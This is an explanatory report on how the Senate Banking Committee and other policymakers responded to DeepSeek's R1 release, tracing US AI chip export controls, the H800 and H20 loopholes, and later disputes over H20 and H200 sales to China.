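# The Senate Banking Committee and the DeepSeek episode of January 2025

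## The R1 release, the chip rules and the committee's powers

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that became widely known in January 2025, when it released R1, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers (a "reasoning model"). R1 rivalled the leading American models of the time, although the United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (the Banking Committee) oversees those restrictions. Its members had to decide whether R1 showed that the restrictions did not work or that the government had made them too loose. The answer depends a good deal on which chips Chinese companies could lawfully buy, and when.

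### January 2025

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a model it had released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training cluster of 2,048 H800s, chips that the American company Nvidia made for Chinese customers. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

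American companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and DeepSeek claimed to have matched or beaten their products at a much lower cost, Bloomberg Government reported in *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). If the claim was true, the world might need fewer Nvidia chips than investors had assumed.

Washington's chip restrictions rested on a similar assumption, since they could slow China only if it needed the chips. A cheap, capable Chinese model suggested that China might need fewer than American officials thought. Yet the chips DeepSeek named in its own report were American, so the model could equally be evidence that too many had got through. Few people in Congress claimed to know which explanation was right. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican who was not on the Banking Committee, told reporters that week that China might be lying, or might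 have found a technique that needed less electricity and fewer chips.

### The chip rules, 2022 to 2025

Export controls forbid companies to send certain goods or technology abroad, or require them to get a government licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. On 7 October 2022 it announced its first broad limits on AI chips for China in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), and the chip limits took effect on 21 October. BIS justified the limits by saying that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens.

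The 2022 rule set two limits for chips, one on processing power and one on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's leading chip that year, the H100, exceeded both, so Nvidia could never lawfully sell it to China without a licence. But the rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia needed to lower only one of the two figures.

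Nvidia's H800, on sale from the spring of 2023, kept the H100's processing power for AI work but had slower links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that Nvidia cut the link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with the regulations, which was legal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its explainer on the rules that Nvidia had designed its China chips around the limit on link speed.

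BIS came to regard the result as a gap. In the preamble to its next rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it wrote that some chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It announced the rule on 17 October 2023. The effective date was 17 November according to the official text, but 16 November according to the press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts nearly seven months in which Chinese firms could buy the H800 before the government blocked it.

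The 2023 rule dropped the test of link speed altogether and put two other measures at its centre:

- *Total processing performance* combines the number of operations a chip can perform per second with the number of bits in each operation. A chip's score is the highest figure it reaches in any number format.
- *Performance density* is that score divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. BIS added it so that buyers could not simply collect a larger number of small chips.

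A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its processing score reached 4,800, or if the score reached 1,600 and the density reached 5.92. For somewhat weaker chips, with scores starting at 1,600 or 2,400 depending on their density, sellers had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for a decision before shipping to China. The H800 had the same processing power as the H100, so its slower links no longer exempted it from the licence requirement.

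CSET explained that the same rule also extended the chip limits to 43 more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever their subsidiaries bought the chips. BIS did this partly because it had seen reports of Chinese firms getting chips through third countries. Chinese firms could still rent time on restricted chips from foreign cloud companies.

Nvidia responded with the H20. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density. This time the loss of processing power was severe. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) put the later H200, which has the same processor die as the H100 but more and better memory, at almost six times the processing power of the H20. But BIS no longer tested link speed and had set no limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its own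 memory, so Nvidia could keep both high. The trade site Guru3D, in *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*, reported links of 900 gigabytes per second, though it had not yet confirmed the figure.

| Chip | Processing power | Links between chips | Memory bandwidth | Sale to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Full | 900 GB/s | High | Never lawful |
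| H800 | Same as H100 | 400 GB/s | Same as H100 | Lawful until late 2023 |
| H20 | Roughly a sixth of H100 | 900 GB/s (reported) | Higher than H100 | Still lawful in January 2025 |

The Biden administration issued the last rule in the sequence, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, one week before R1's release and in the administration's final days. It dealt mostly with countries other than China. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule gave many countries a fixed allocation of computing power, eased exports to destinations that the bureau considered safe, and for the first time controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of certain advanced closed models. It placed no new limits on the H20. Companies had 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of the rule, so it could not have affected how DeepSeek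 trained R1. In May the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce the requirements, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recorded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### Training, inference and what Nvidia cut

The H800 and the H20 have different weaknesses. How much these matter depends on whether the chips are used for training, which produces a model, or inference, which runs it for users.

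During training, a chip processes many pieces of text at once, so it uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. Processing power therefore usually limits training speed. The speed of the links between chips also matters, because a large model runs on hundreds or thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, and slow links leave expensive processors idle.

Good engineering can recover much of that lost time. DeepSeek's programmers wrote their own code for moving data between chips and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating during transfers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, they also saved enough memory to do without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits the arithmetic of each layer of the model across several chips and so requires constant traffic between them. A skilled team could thus work around the H800's slow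 link, but the H20's handicap is harder to overcome because the processor itself can do less arithmetic, which better scheduling cannot fix.

During inference, by contrast, a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the relevant parts of the model and a stored record of the conversation so far from memory, but does comparatively little arithmetic with them. Zhao and colleagues identify memory access as the main bottleneck at this stage. A chip with a modest processor and fast memory, such as the H20, can therefore do well at inference.

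IFP said the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 for inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gave the same figure for peak output, with a 25% shorter wait between tokens, but tied the advantage to low batch sizes, when a chip handles few requests together. Larger batches require more computation, so the H100's greater processing power should start to matter. Both publications were arguing for a ban on the H20, and it is safest to say that the chip is better than the H100 for some inference work rather than all of it.

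Link speed can also limit inference. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and in a large installation those parts sit on different chips. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could produce a theoretical maximum of about 67 tokens per second for a user with the 400-gigabit-per-second network cards in their example, and about 1,200 with links eighteen times as fast. Real systems are slower, but these figures suggest that fast links are useful even to a company that only wants to run its models.

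R1 made all this more pressing because a reasoning model gets better answers by writing more tokens, so it uses far more inference than an ordinary chatbot. IFP pointed out that developers had also come to use inference to build models. They use it to generate training data and to carry out reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and learns from the ones that score well. BIS had written its 2022 and 2023 limits mainly to restrict training. By January 2025, a chip that was poor at conventional training could still contribute substantially to a frontier model, and Nvidia was free to sell such a chip to China.

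### Why a banking committee

The *Standing Rules of the Senate* assign export controls to the Banking Committee. The Commerce Committee covers science and technology policy, but its list of subjects does not include export controls.

This division awkwardly splits related nominations between the two committees. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Committee held the confirmation hearing of Howard Lutnick, President Trump's choice for Commerce Secretary, on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's fall. The Banking Committee handles the nominee to run BIS, and it did not question Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer and former Commerce official, until 27 February. Hill Heat's *Nomination of Stephen Miran* (2025) lists his hearing alongside those of three nominees for economic and housing posts.

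In 2025, Republicans held 13 of the committee's 24 seats and Democrats held 11. Tim Scott of South Carolina was chairman, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts was ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The committee's announcement, *Scott Celebrates Historic Milestones* (2025), lists Mike Rounds of South Dakota, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Jim Banks of Indiana among the Republicans. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) lists Mark Warner of Virginia and Andy Kim of New Jersey among the Democrats. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who joined Warren in her first letter about DeepSeek, was not a member.

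A subcommittee on national security and international trade and finance handles much of the detailed work. Ballotpedia's *United States Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* lists Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, as its chairman for 2025 and 2026 and Kim as its ranking member, with Ricketts and Banks among its other members. Warner chaired it for the previous four years, when BIS wrote the first two chip rules.

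The committee cannot rewrite a BIS rule by itself; Congress would have to pass a law. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the committee a right to information, set out in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls and the section that follows it. The President must notify the committee in advance of any proposed change to the export regulations and explain the reasons. The Commerce Department must hand over information obtained under those regulations, including licence applications, when the chairman or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction asks for it. Warren could therefore make such a request without Scott's agreement, which is unusual leverage for a senator in the minority.

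She might not have been able to publish the answer. If a company has supplied information in confidence, neither the committee nor any member may disclose it unless the full committee, which had a Republican majority, decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. A more basic difficulty in DeepSeek's case is that a licence file exists only if an exporter has applied for a licence, and Nvidia needed none to sell H800s before the 2023 rule or H20s in January 2025. The files could help more with smuggling, since the right also covers what BIS learns in its investigations.

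Warren and Hawley did not use the committee's powers when they wrote to Lutnick on 3 February 2025. He was still a nominee and had no legal duty to reply.

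## Warren's case that loopholes let DeepSeek train R1

Lutnick had already discussed DeepSeek at his hearing on 29 January, when Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, asked how he would deal with Chinese threats in technology markets. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025), he said DeepSeek had relied on Meta's open AI platform and on Nvidia chips, "which they bought tons of, and they found their ways around it". He said the Chinese could compete if they wanted to, but they had to "stop using our tools to compete with us".

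Lutnick went further when Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, mentioned that DeepSeek had allegedly used older chips that complied with the export rules. "I do not believe that DeepSeek was done all above board," Lutnick replied, and he accused the Chinese of stealing American intellectual property. He compared export controls without tariffs behind them to a game of whack-a-mole.

Lutnick offered no evidence in these exchanges, and only his remark about Nvidia concerned export controls. Even that remark was ambiguous, because a company that bought H800s in the summer of 2023 got around the purpose of the 2022 rule without breaking it. He was also far more cautious in writing. When Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, asked what would happen to the Biden administration's new AI chip rule, Lutnick (2025), in *Democratic Questions for the Record*, replied that he could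 not predict the outcome before his confirmation.

### The letter of 3 February

In their letter to Lutnick, posted on the Senate Banking Committee website, Warren and Hawley quoted his line that "the answer's got to be no" and said they agreed. Their account of DeepSeek put most of the blame on American chip companies and the officials who had listened to them. The Washington Post, in *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025), called it a "populist appeal".

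The senators wrote that "DeepSeek is an export control failure" and called this conclusion "beyond dispute". They reasoned that DeepSeek had needed many advanced American chips to train R1, including the H800 "and possibly the more advanced H100". The Biden administration had restricted such chips in 2022 but left a loophole for the H800. Officials moved to close it, but Nvidia and other chipmakers lobbied them into delaying the correction for over a year, and Chinese companies stockpiled chips in the meantime. The senators also wrote that the industry shipped tens of thousands of restricted chips, such as the H100, to brokers in Singapore and elsewhere, who smuggled them into China. They argued that if the government had acted promptly and enforced its rules, DeepSeek "would likely not have been able to train R1 as effectively".

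They presented DeepSeek as one case among several. SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, was on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which companies may not send controlled American goods without a licence. Yet they wrote that it had used American technology to make advanced chips for Huawei since mid-2023 without consequences. Some of its most advanced plants were not on the list and could still buy American equipment. Sugon, a supercomputer company that works for the Chinese military, was on the list but was reportedly buying through another company.

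Warren's argument is serious because R1's success reveals little about what strict controls would achieve if DeepSeek trained the model on chips that the United States had never really kept out of China. BIS had conceded part of this in the preamble to its 2023 rule. A remark by DeepSeek's chief executive also lends the argument some support. In a later letter on the Senate Banking Committee website, Warren and Andy Kim noted that he had called the ban on chip shipments his biggest problem, though they took the remark from an opinion article.

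The senators' claim about R1's training was also more modest than their headline. If BIS had applied its 2023 limits from the start, the best chip Nvidia could have sold to China without a licence would have been something like the H20, which has roughly a sixth of the H800's processing power. DeepSeek would have needed about 12,000 H20s to match the raw processing power of its 2,048 H800s. The H20's faster links would have made up some of the difference, but training would still have been slower or more expensive. That fits the senators' phrase "as effectively", which is a much weaker claim than saying DeepSeek could not have built R1.

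### Four requests and three questions

Warren and Hawley asked Lutnick to take four steps as soon as the Senate confirmed him:

1. *Strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule*, which Nvidia and other companies wanted the new administration to weaken or withdraw.
2. *Restrict the H20 and equivalent chips.* The senators considered computing power for running models at least as important as computing power for training them. They expected China's supply of such chips to determine how fast it could put AI to military and surveillance use.
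3. *Clamp down on smuggling*, with "know-your-customer" rules to stop American companies from selling to obvious fronts for blacklisted firms.
4. *Add CXMT to the Entity List* and apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is a Chinese maker of memory chips. The senators warned that it would soon be able to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

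Little of this would have stopped the purchases at the centre of the letter. BIS had closed the H800 loophole about fifteen months earlier. The H20 was not among the chips the senators believed had trained R1, and they did not suggest that CXMT had supplied DeepSeek. The requests about the H20 and CXMT concerned what China might do next. Only the measures against diversion addressed a way DeepSeek might still have been getting chips.

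The senators also asked Lutnick to answer three questions by 18 February. First, they asked whether he would review how DeepSeek had obtained its chips and close whatever loopholes he found. Second, they asked whether he would add SMIC's remaining plants and Nettrix, an alias of Sugon, to the Entity List, and what he would do about diversion through Singapore. Third, they asked him to commit to protecting BIS from industry influence, for instance by hiring senior staff with no prior ties to industry or lobbying firms.

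The first question was probably the most useful of the three, because a proper review could have shown how much of the senators' account was right. Lutnick does not appear to have published a reply.

### Lawful purchases, smuggled chips and dates

The main weakness of the Senate Banking Committee letter is that it treats two kinds of chip purchase as a single failure. After naming the H800 and the H100, Warren and Hawley write that these chips "are currently prohibited" and that DeepSeek "should not have been able to acquire them". Both chips were prohibited in February 2025, but only the H100 had been prohibited all along. Warren and Hawley knew this, because they went on to describe the loophole for the H800.

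The two possibilities call for different remedies. If DeepSeek used H800s that it bought before BIS restricted them, then BIS had set its limits badly and taken too long to fix them, and more enforcement officers would not have helped. If it used smuggled H100s, the limits were adequate but poorly enforced.

The evidence for the two was also very uneven. DeepSeek had reported using H800s. For the H100, the senators cited a Bloomberg article about an American investigation into whether DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through firms in Singapore. Because the investigation was still open, it supported only the claim that DeepSeek had "possibly" used H100s. Smugglers may well have moved tens of thousands of chips into China without any of them reaching DeepSeek. Only a narrower claim was close to "beyond dispute", namely that DeepSeek had used American chips that BIS later decided it should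 not have let China buy.

Parts of the letter's timeline are also unsound. Just over a year passed between the first chip limits and the correction, but the senators attributed a delay of that length to lobbying, which would mean that BIS had been ready to correct the rule almost as soon as it issued it. The news report they cited for the H800 dates from March 2023, so Chinese companies could not have stockpiled that chip for the whole year. The senators did not say when BIS would have acted if Nvidia had not lobbied. Their source on the lobbying is a New York Times article of 5 October 2023, less than two weeks before BIS announced the correction.

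They also misdated the Biden administration's ban on shipments of high-bandwidth memory to China, writing December 2023 instead of December 2024. Warren gave the right date in a Senate Banking Committee letter of 15 April 2025, citing the rule BIS published on 5 December 2024. The correct date helps her case on CXMT, since it means that a Chinese supplier might have replaced the banned memory before the ban had much time to work.

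### Kessler's answers

Warren tried again in a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the nominee to run BIS, on 26 February, the day before his hearing. Hawley did not sign this letter, which the Senate Banking Committee has also put online. Warren wrote that "in light of DeepSeek" the United States had to clamp down on smuggling, restrict the H20 and place comprehensive controls on CXMT. She hoped Kessler would strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, and she asked for written answers to her questions before the committee voted. Kessler and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Democratic senator urges Trump Commerce nominee to take hard line on China* (2025).

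At the hearing, Kessler (2025) warned in *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler* that China was catching up in artificial intelligence and other fields. He promised strong enforcement but also wanted "a balanced approach" that would spare American companies overly complex rules. His statement did not mention DeepSeek. He later wrote that he had raised concerns about the AI Diffusion Rule during the hearing.

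Unlike Lutnick, Kessler replied to Warren. In his written answers, he agreed that the United States had not used export controls aggressively enough for some technologies, though he did not name any. He declined to prejudge whether CXMT belonged on the Entity List but promised to review the matter. He intended to look for "more effective, less burdensome" alternatives to the AI Diffusion Rule. When Warren asked whether he could imagine taking a company off the Entity List, or relaxing controls on semiconductors, at the request of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Kessler answered "No."

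Warren had demanded action on the H20 in the body of her letter, but none of her questions about export controls named the chip or DeepSeek, and the nominee's answers on chips mentioned neither. This looks like a missed opportunity, because a nominee awaiting a vote has more reason to make commitments than an official already in office.

On 6 March, Scott reported Kessler's nomination and three others to the full Senate, as the Congressional Record's *Executive Reports of Committees* (2025) shows. The committee had split along party lines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Kessler Confirmed to Lead BIS* (2025). Warren opposed all four nominees because she found their answers unsatisfactory. She objected to Kessler's hesitance to acknowledge geopolitical threats, according to a meeting summary by LegiPlex (2025), a legislative tracking service.

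The Senate confirmed Kessler as head of BIS on 13 March by 54 votes to 45 (Congressional Record, *Vote on Kessler Nomination*, 2025). Mondaq's *Senate Confirms New Leader of BIS* noted that the bureau had apparently stopped reviewing licence applications the month before and had issued no official guidance since.

### From the H20 to the H200

The request to restrict the H20 came closest to success. By April 2025 the Commerce Department had a plan to do so, but press reports said it had put the plan on hold after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner with President Trump. Warren protested to Lutnick in her Senate Banking Committee letter of 15 April. She wrote that reasoning models such as R1 had increased demand for the H20, and that companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly ordered more than a million of the chips, worth at least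 $16 billion.

She also argued that American companies could not get enough AI chips, so Nvidia's sales to China left fewer for American startups. She and Hawley had not made this argument in February. It made the H20 an economic issue as well as a military one, and she repeated it in most of her later writing on the subject.

The administration blocked H20 sales that same month. The department had been planning a restriction before Warren's April letter, so it is hard to know whether she influenced the decision. The administration allowed the sales again in July.

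Five Democrats, including Warren and Mark Warner, wrote to Lutnick on 28 July. They called the decision "an abrupt departure" from the administration's position in April, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision* (2025). They accepted that the H20 differed in capability from the most advanced chips, such as the H100, but argued that the deciding factor should be what it gave Chinese companies that Chinese-made chips could not. By that test, even a chip well behind the best American ones could be too capable to sell. The senators also objected that the administration was trading away security controls in talks with China without consulting Congress.

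Hawley was milder. He had introduced a bill in January to prohibit exports of AI technology to China, but he called the July decision "not my favorite thing", according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025).

On 3 December, Warren and Kim urged Lutnick not to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Their Senate Banking Committee letter cites the February letter about DeepSeek as an example of objections to H20 sales from lawmakers across the political spectrum. They pointed out that the Justice Department had charged several people in November with trying to smuggle the same chips that the administration was now considering approving.

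Trump approved H200 sales on 8 December, subject to a 25% fee. Hours earlier, the Justice Department had announced that it had shut down a network that smuggled H200s into China. Seven Democrats responded on 12 December with another letter, also posted on the Senate Banking Committee website. They reminded Lutnick of what he had said about American tools at his confirmation hearing and asked him twelve questions, including whether he would approve a licence to sell H200s to DeepSeek.

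Ten months after Warren and Hawley asked for a ban on the H20, the administration approved a chip far better suited to training, which Warren saw as worse than refusing the ban.

On 14 July 2026, however, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that H200 shipments to China had begun but were very small, according to the political news service Legis1. By then, BIS had approved licences worth roughly $10 billion.

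### CXMT and the Entity List

BIS does not appear to have put CXMT on the Entity List. The company already faced some controls when Warren took up the matter, and Reuters had reported in January 2025 that a late Biden administration policy change would probably cover more of its facilities. A listing would have gone further, but became less likely as relations with Beijing took priority. At the July 2026 hearing, members of both parties complained to Kessler that BIS had added nobody to the list for eight months.

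The government had also suspended a rule that extended the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Legis1 linked the one-year suspension, due to run until 9 November 2026, to an agreement reached with China in Busan. In 2025 Warren had asked Kessler to consider covering subsidiaries and affiliates automatically, and he had said he would look for ways to make the list more effective. Suspending the rule as part of a deal with Beijing also fits poorly with his one-word answer about Xi.

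In February 2025, Warren criticised the Biden administration for being slow to update its rules. In June 2026, she and Kim made much the same criticism of the Trump administration. Alper (2026) reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department had just issued guidance to close a possible loophole through which companies may have exported the most advanced chips to overseas units of Chinese firms. The two senators blamed the administration's failure to update the regulations over the previous year and a half and called on Lutnick to testify.

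Warren sent two more letters in July 2026. On 17 July she asked Kessler about loopholes that BIS had created by abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, and on 29 July she asked him and Lutnick about reports that the bureau was no longer issuing licences on time (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

Kessler had moved closer to Warren's view, at least on enforcement. He told the House committee that his enforcement unit was "overburdened" and asked for an extra $215 million, which would bring the bureau's budget to $450 million and pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers.

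### The GAIN AI Act and other bills

As an alternative to persuading Lutnick and Kessler, Warren and her Republican colleague Jim Banks backed the GAIN AI Act, which would put American demand for advanced chips ahead of exports. The stricter SAFE Chips Act would ban such exports to certain countries. The Senate Banking Committee letter of 12 December 2025 cites both bills as evidence of concern across the political spectrum.

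The GAIN AI Act grew out of the worry about shortages that Warren had raised in April 2025. It would give American buyers priority, a weaker measure than the outright restriction she had wanted for the H20 because it does less to stop sales when chips are plentiful. But Republicans can more easily support it, since they can defend it as help for American business. Warren had found another Republican partner in July 2025, when she and Mike Rounds asked the administration to bring back parts of the AI Diffusion Rule (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

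The committee was slow to take up the bills before it. At a hearing on AI on 11 June 2026, Warren and other members called for a markup of bipartisan legislation to keep advanced AI chips out of China (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). In a markup, a committee amends a bill and votes on it. A vote needed Scott's agreement, whereas a request for licence files did not.

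## Senators and experts who drew other conclusions

### Waiting for better evidence

Warren and Hawley took two weeks to conclude that DeepSeek was an export control failure, while other members of the Banking Committee were still asking what the company had done. In the last week of January 2025, Mark Warner told reporters he had many questions, including whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", Bloomberg Government reported. He wanted to think through how to keep the most advanced American models from China and said he had some ideas for changes.

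Mike Rounds thought the United States was "on the right track" but had to stay ahead of a "very aggressive" China, and he wanted incentives to keep companies building at home. The consultancy FGS Global listed him among those who feared that DeepSeek had improperly distilled American technology. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

There were good reasons to wait. DeepSeek had published the size of one cluster and the cost of one training run. Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers, pointed out in the newsletter ChinaTalk that the cost excluded staff, data, infrastructure and earlier experiments. Outsiders also did not know how much the company had relied on distillation, which here meant training its models on the outputs of American ones. If distillation explained much of DeepSeek's success, stricter limits on chip sales would have addressed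 only part of the problem.

Experts still disagreed about distillation in May 2025, when Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee that DeepSeek's progress was "straight-up stealing". Helen Toner of CSET replied that many American developers used the same technique and that DeepSeek had been "genuinely innovating", according to the transcript in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025). She had no inside information, but she thought distillation was a small part of how DeepSeek built the model.

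The drawback of waiting was that Nvidia could go on selling H20s to China. By the end of July, both senators had signed letters urging tighter controls.

### Why a ban takes years to show

Rounds may have meant that the chip rules were working, but he did not say so. Researchers and witnesses argued in more detail that the rules were working.

When a government bans sales of a chip, buyers keep the ones they already have. A data centre that a Chinese company filled with H800s in 2023 can train models for years, so at first the company has about as much computing power as before. The ban starts to hold the company back when it wants to expand or replace old machines, while its American competitors buy newer chips that it cannot get.

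Heim and Huang dated the first real restrictions to October 2023, because the H800, which could be exported to China until then, had performed much like the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. On that view, the restrictions were little more than a year old when DeepSeek released V3. Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building centres with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the real test of the restrictions to come when the Chinese centres needed upgrading.

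The two researchers also expected the controls to affect the whole industry more than any single training run. AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their computing power to run models for users, so a company short of chips might train one excellent model and then struggle to serve it to millions of people.

DeepSeek's low training cost is compatible with this argument. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim wrote in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that for twelve years, better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Somebody was therefore likely to produce a much cheaper model. Companies with more chips could use the same savings to build more powerful models.

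Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion in January 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older, with a cost saving no greater than the usual trend. In his view, the controls had to stop China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful systems to need in 2026 or 2027, and were not designed to keep out a few tens of thousands. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $100 billion.

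Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei had a commercial interest in the question. His argument is also stronger as a defence of the controls than as evidence that they worked. He thought DeepSeek's resources were not much more limited than those of American companies, and if that is right, R1 was not yet a real test of the controls.

Supporters of the controls often cite a remark by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive. It comes from an interview that a publication of the Chinese media company 36Kr ran in July 2024, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. Asked about plans to raise money, Liang replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is good evidence that the ban hurt DeepSeek, but it does not show how much, since Liang was speaking six months before R1 and his company went on to build the model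 anyway.

Liang also estimated in the interview that the best Chinese developers needed twice the computing power because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data. Heim and Huang wrote that DeepSeek's leadership had acknowledged a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, but Liang was describing a gap in efficiency, which better research could close without more chips.

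Toner defended the controls at the same House hearing in May 2025, saying they showed at least "the signs of being a huge success", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). She said DeepSeek had imported its chips during a gap in the controls in 2023 and could no longer buy that kind. Warren had cited the same gap in calling the controls a failure, but Toner regarded it as a mistake that BIS had since corrected.

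CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI* reports that Gregory Allen of CSIS asked another House committee to consider where China's industry would be if American policy had been different. This is the right comparison, but nobody can directly observe what would have happened.

More evidence was available by 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Banking Committee on 11 June that the export controls were "biting". He said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. He also pointed to Chinese executives' complaints about shortages and to brokers' efforts to smuggle chips. Smuggling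 suggests that Chinese companies want more chips than they can lawfully buy, but successful smuggling also weakens the controls.

Liang apparently still considered computing power the main problem. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang reported in July 2026 on minutes of an investor meeting, which neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed as authentic. According to the minutes, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, a longer lag than Amodei had estimated for V3. The two estimates come from different people and are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a growing lag if the controls work with a delay.

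The minutes also complicate Liang's 2024 remark about money. DeepSeek had just raised about $7.4 billion, but he reportedly said that even if the company spent all of it on computing, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest at the time. By then, chip controls were not DeepSeek's only constraint, and they may never have been.

### Efficiency, Huawei and lost sales

Critics of the controls thought a shortage of chips might help China in the long run. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation." American companies with plenty of chips had less reason to use them carefully. If China later learned to make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the more efficient methods.

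In Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued against the export controls on commercial grounds. He called them "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration. He also said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). DW reported his view that customers who could not get American chips would use the "second best", and that their money would help Chinese manufacturers improve.

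Huawei's leaders have said similar things. In February 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he had become less worried about the controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Ren said he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Huawei's chairman later thanked the United States for encouraging Chinese firms to build their own technology, Tom's Hardware reported. Both companies have reasons to say such things, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Huawei wants to appear unstoppable.

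The claim about efficiency is partly right, because the 2022 rule pushed DeepSeek's engineers to work around slow links between chips. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. Lin and Heim added that if scarcity produced better research, startups with few chips would be leading the field. Scarcity also limits how many experiments a company can run.

In his testimony, Feith responded to the argument about Chinese chips. He said China had become dominant or self-sufficient in high-speed rail, solar power, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, and that its push for self-reliance began long before the chip rules. He also rejected Nvidia's market share in China as a measure of success, because selling more chips there could help Chinese companies train better models and compete with American cloud and AI companies elsewhere.

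Huawei's lag is Feith's best evidence, but much of that lag comes from controls on chipmaking machines. He said the clearest success was keeping the most advanced lithography machines from China, which the United States and the Netherlands have worked to do since 2019. Washington could keep those controls and still allow sales of finished chips to China, so Huawei's lag does not settle whether Nvidia should be free to sell there.

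In December 2025 the United States approved H200 sales to China, which partly tested Jensen Huang's argument. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese government ordered companies to buy domestic chips and told customs officers to block H200s at the border. Looser American rules were evidently not enough to win back the market. Feith would expect this of a government that has always wanted independence, though Nvidia could reply that the controls had made Beijing more determined.

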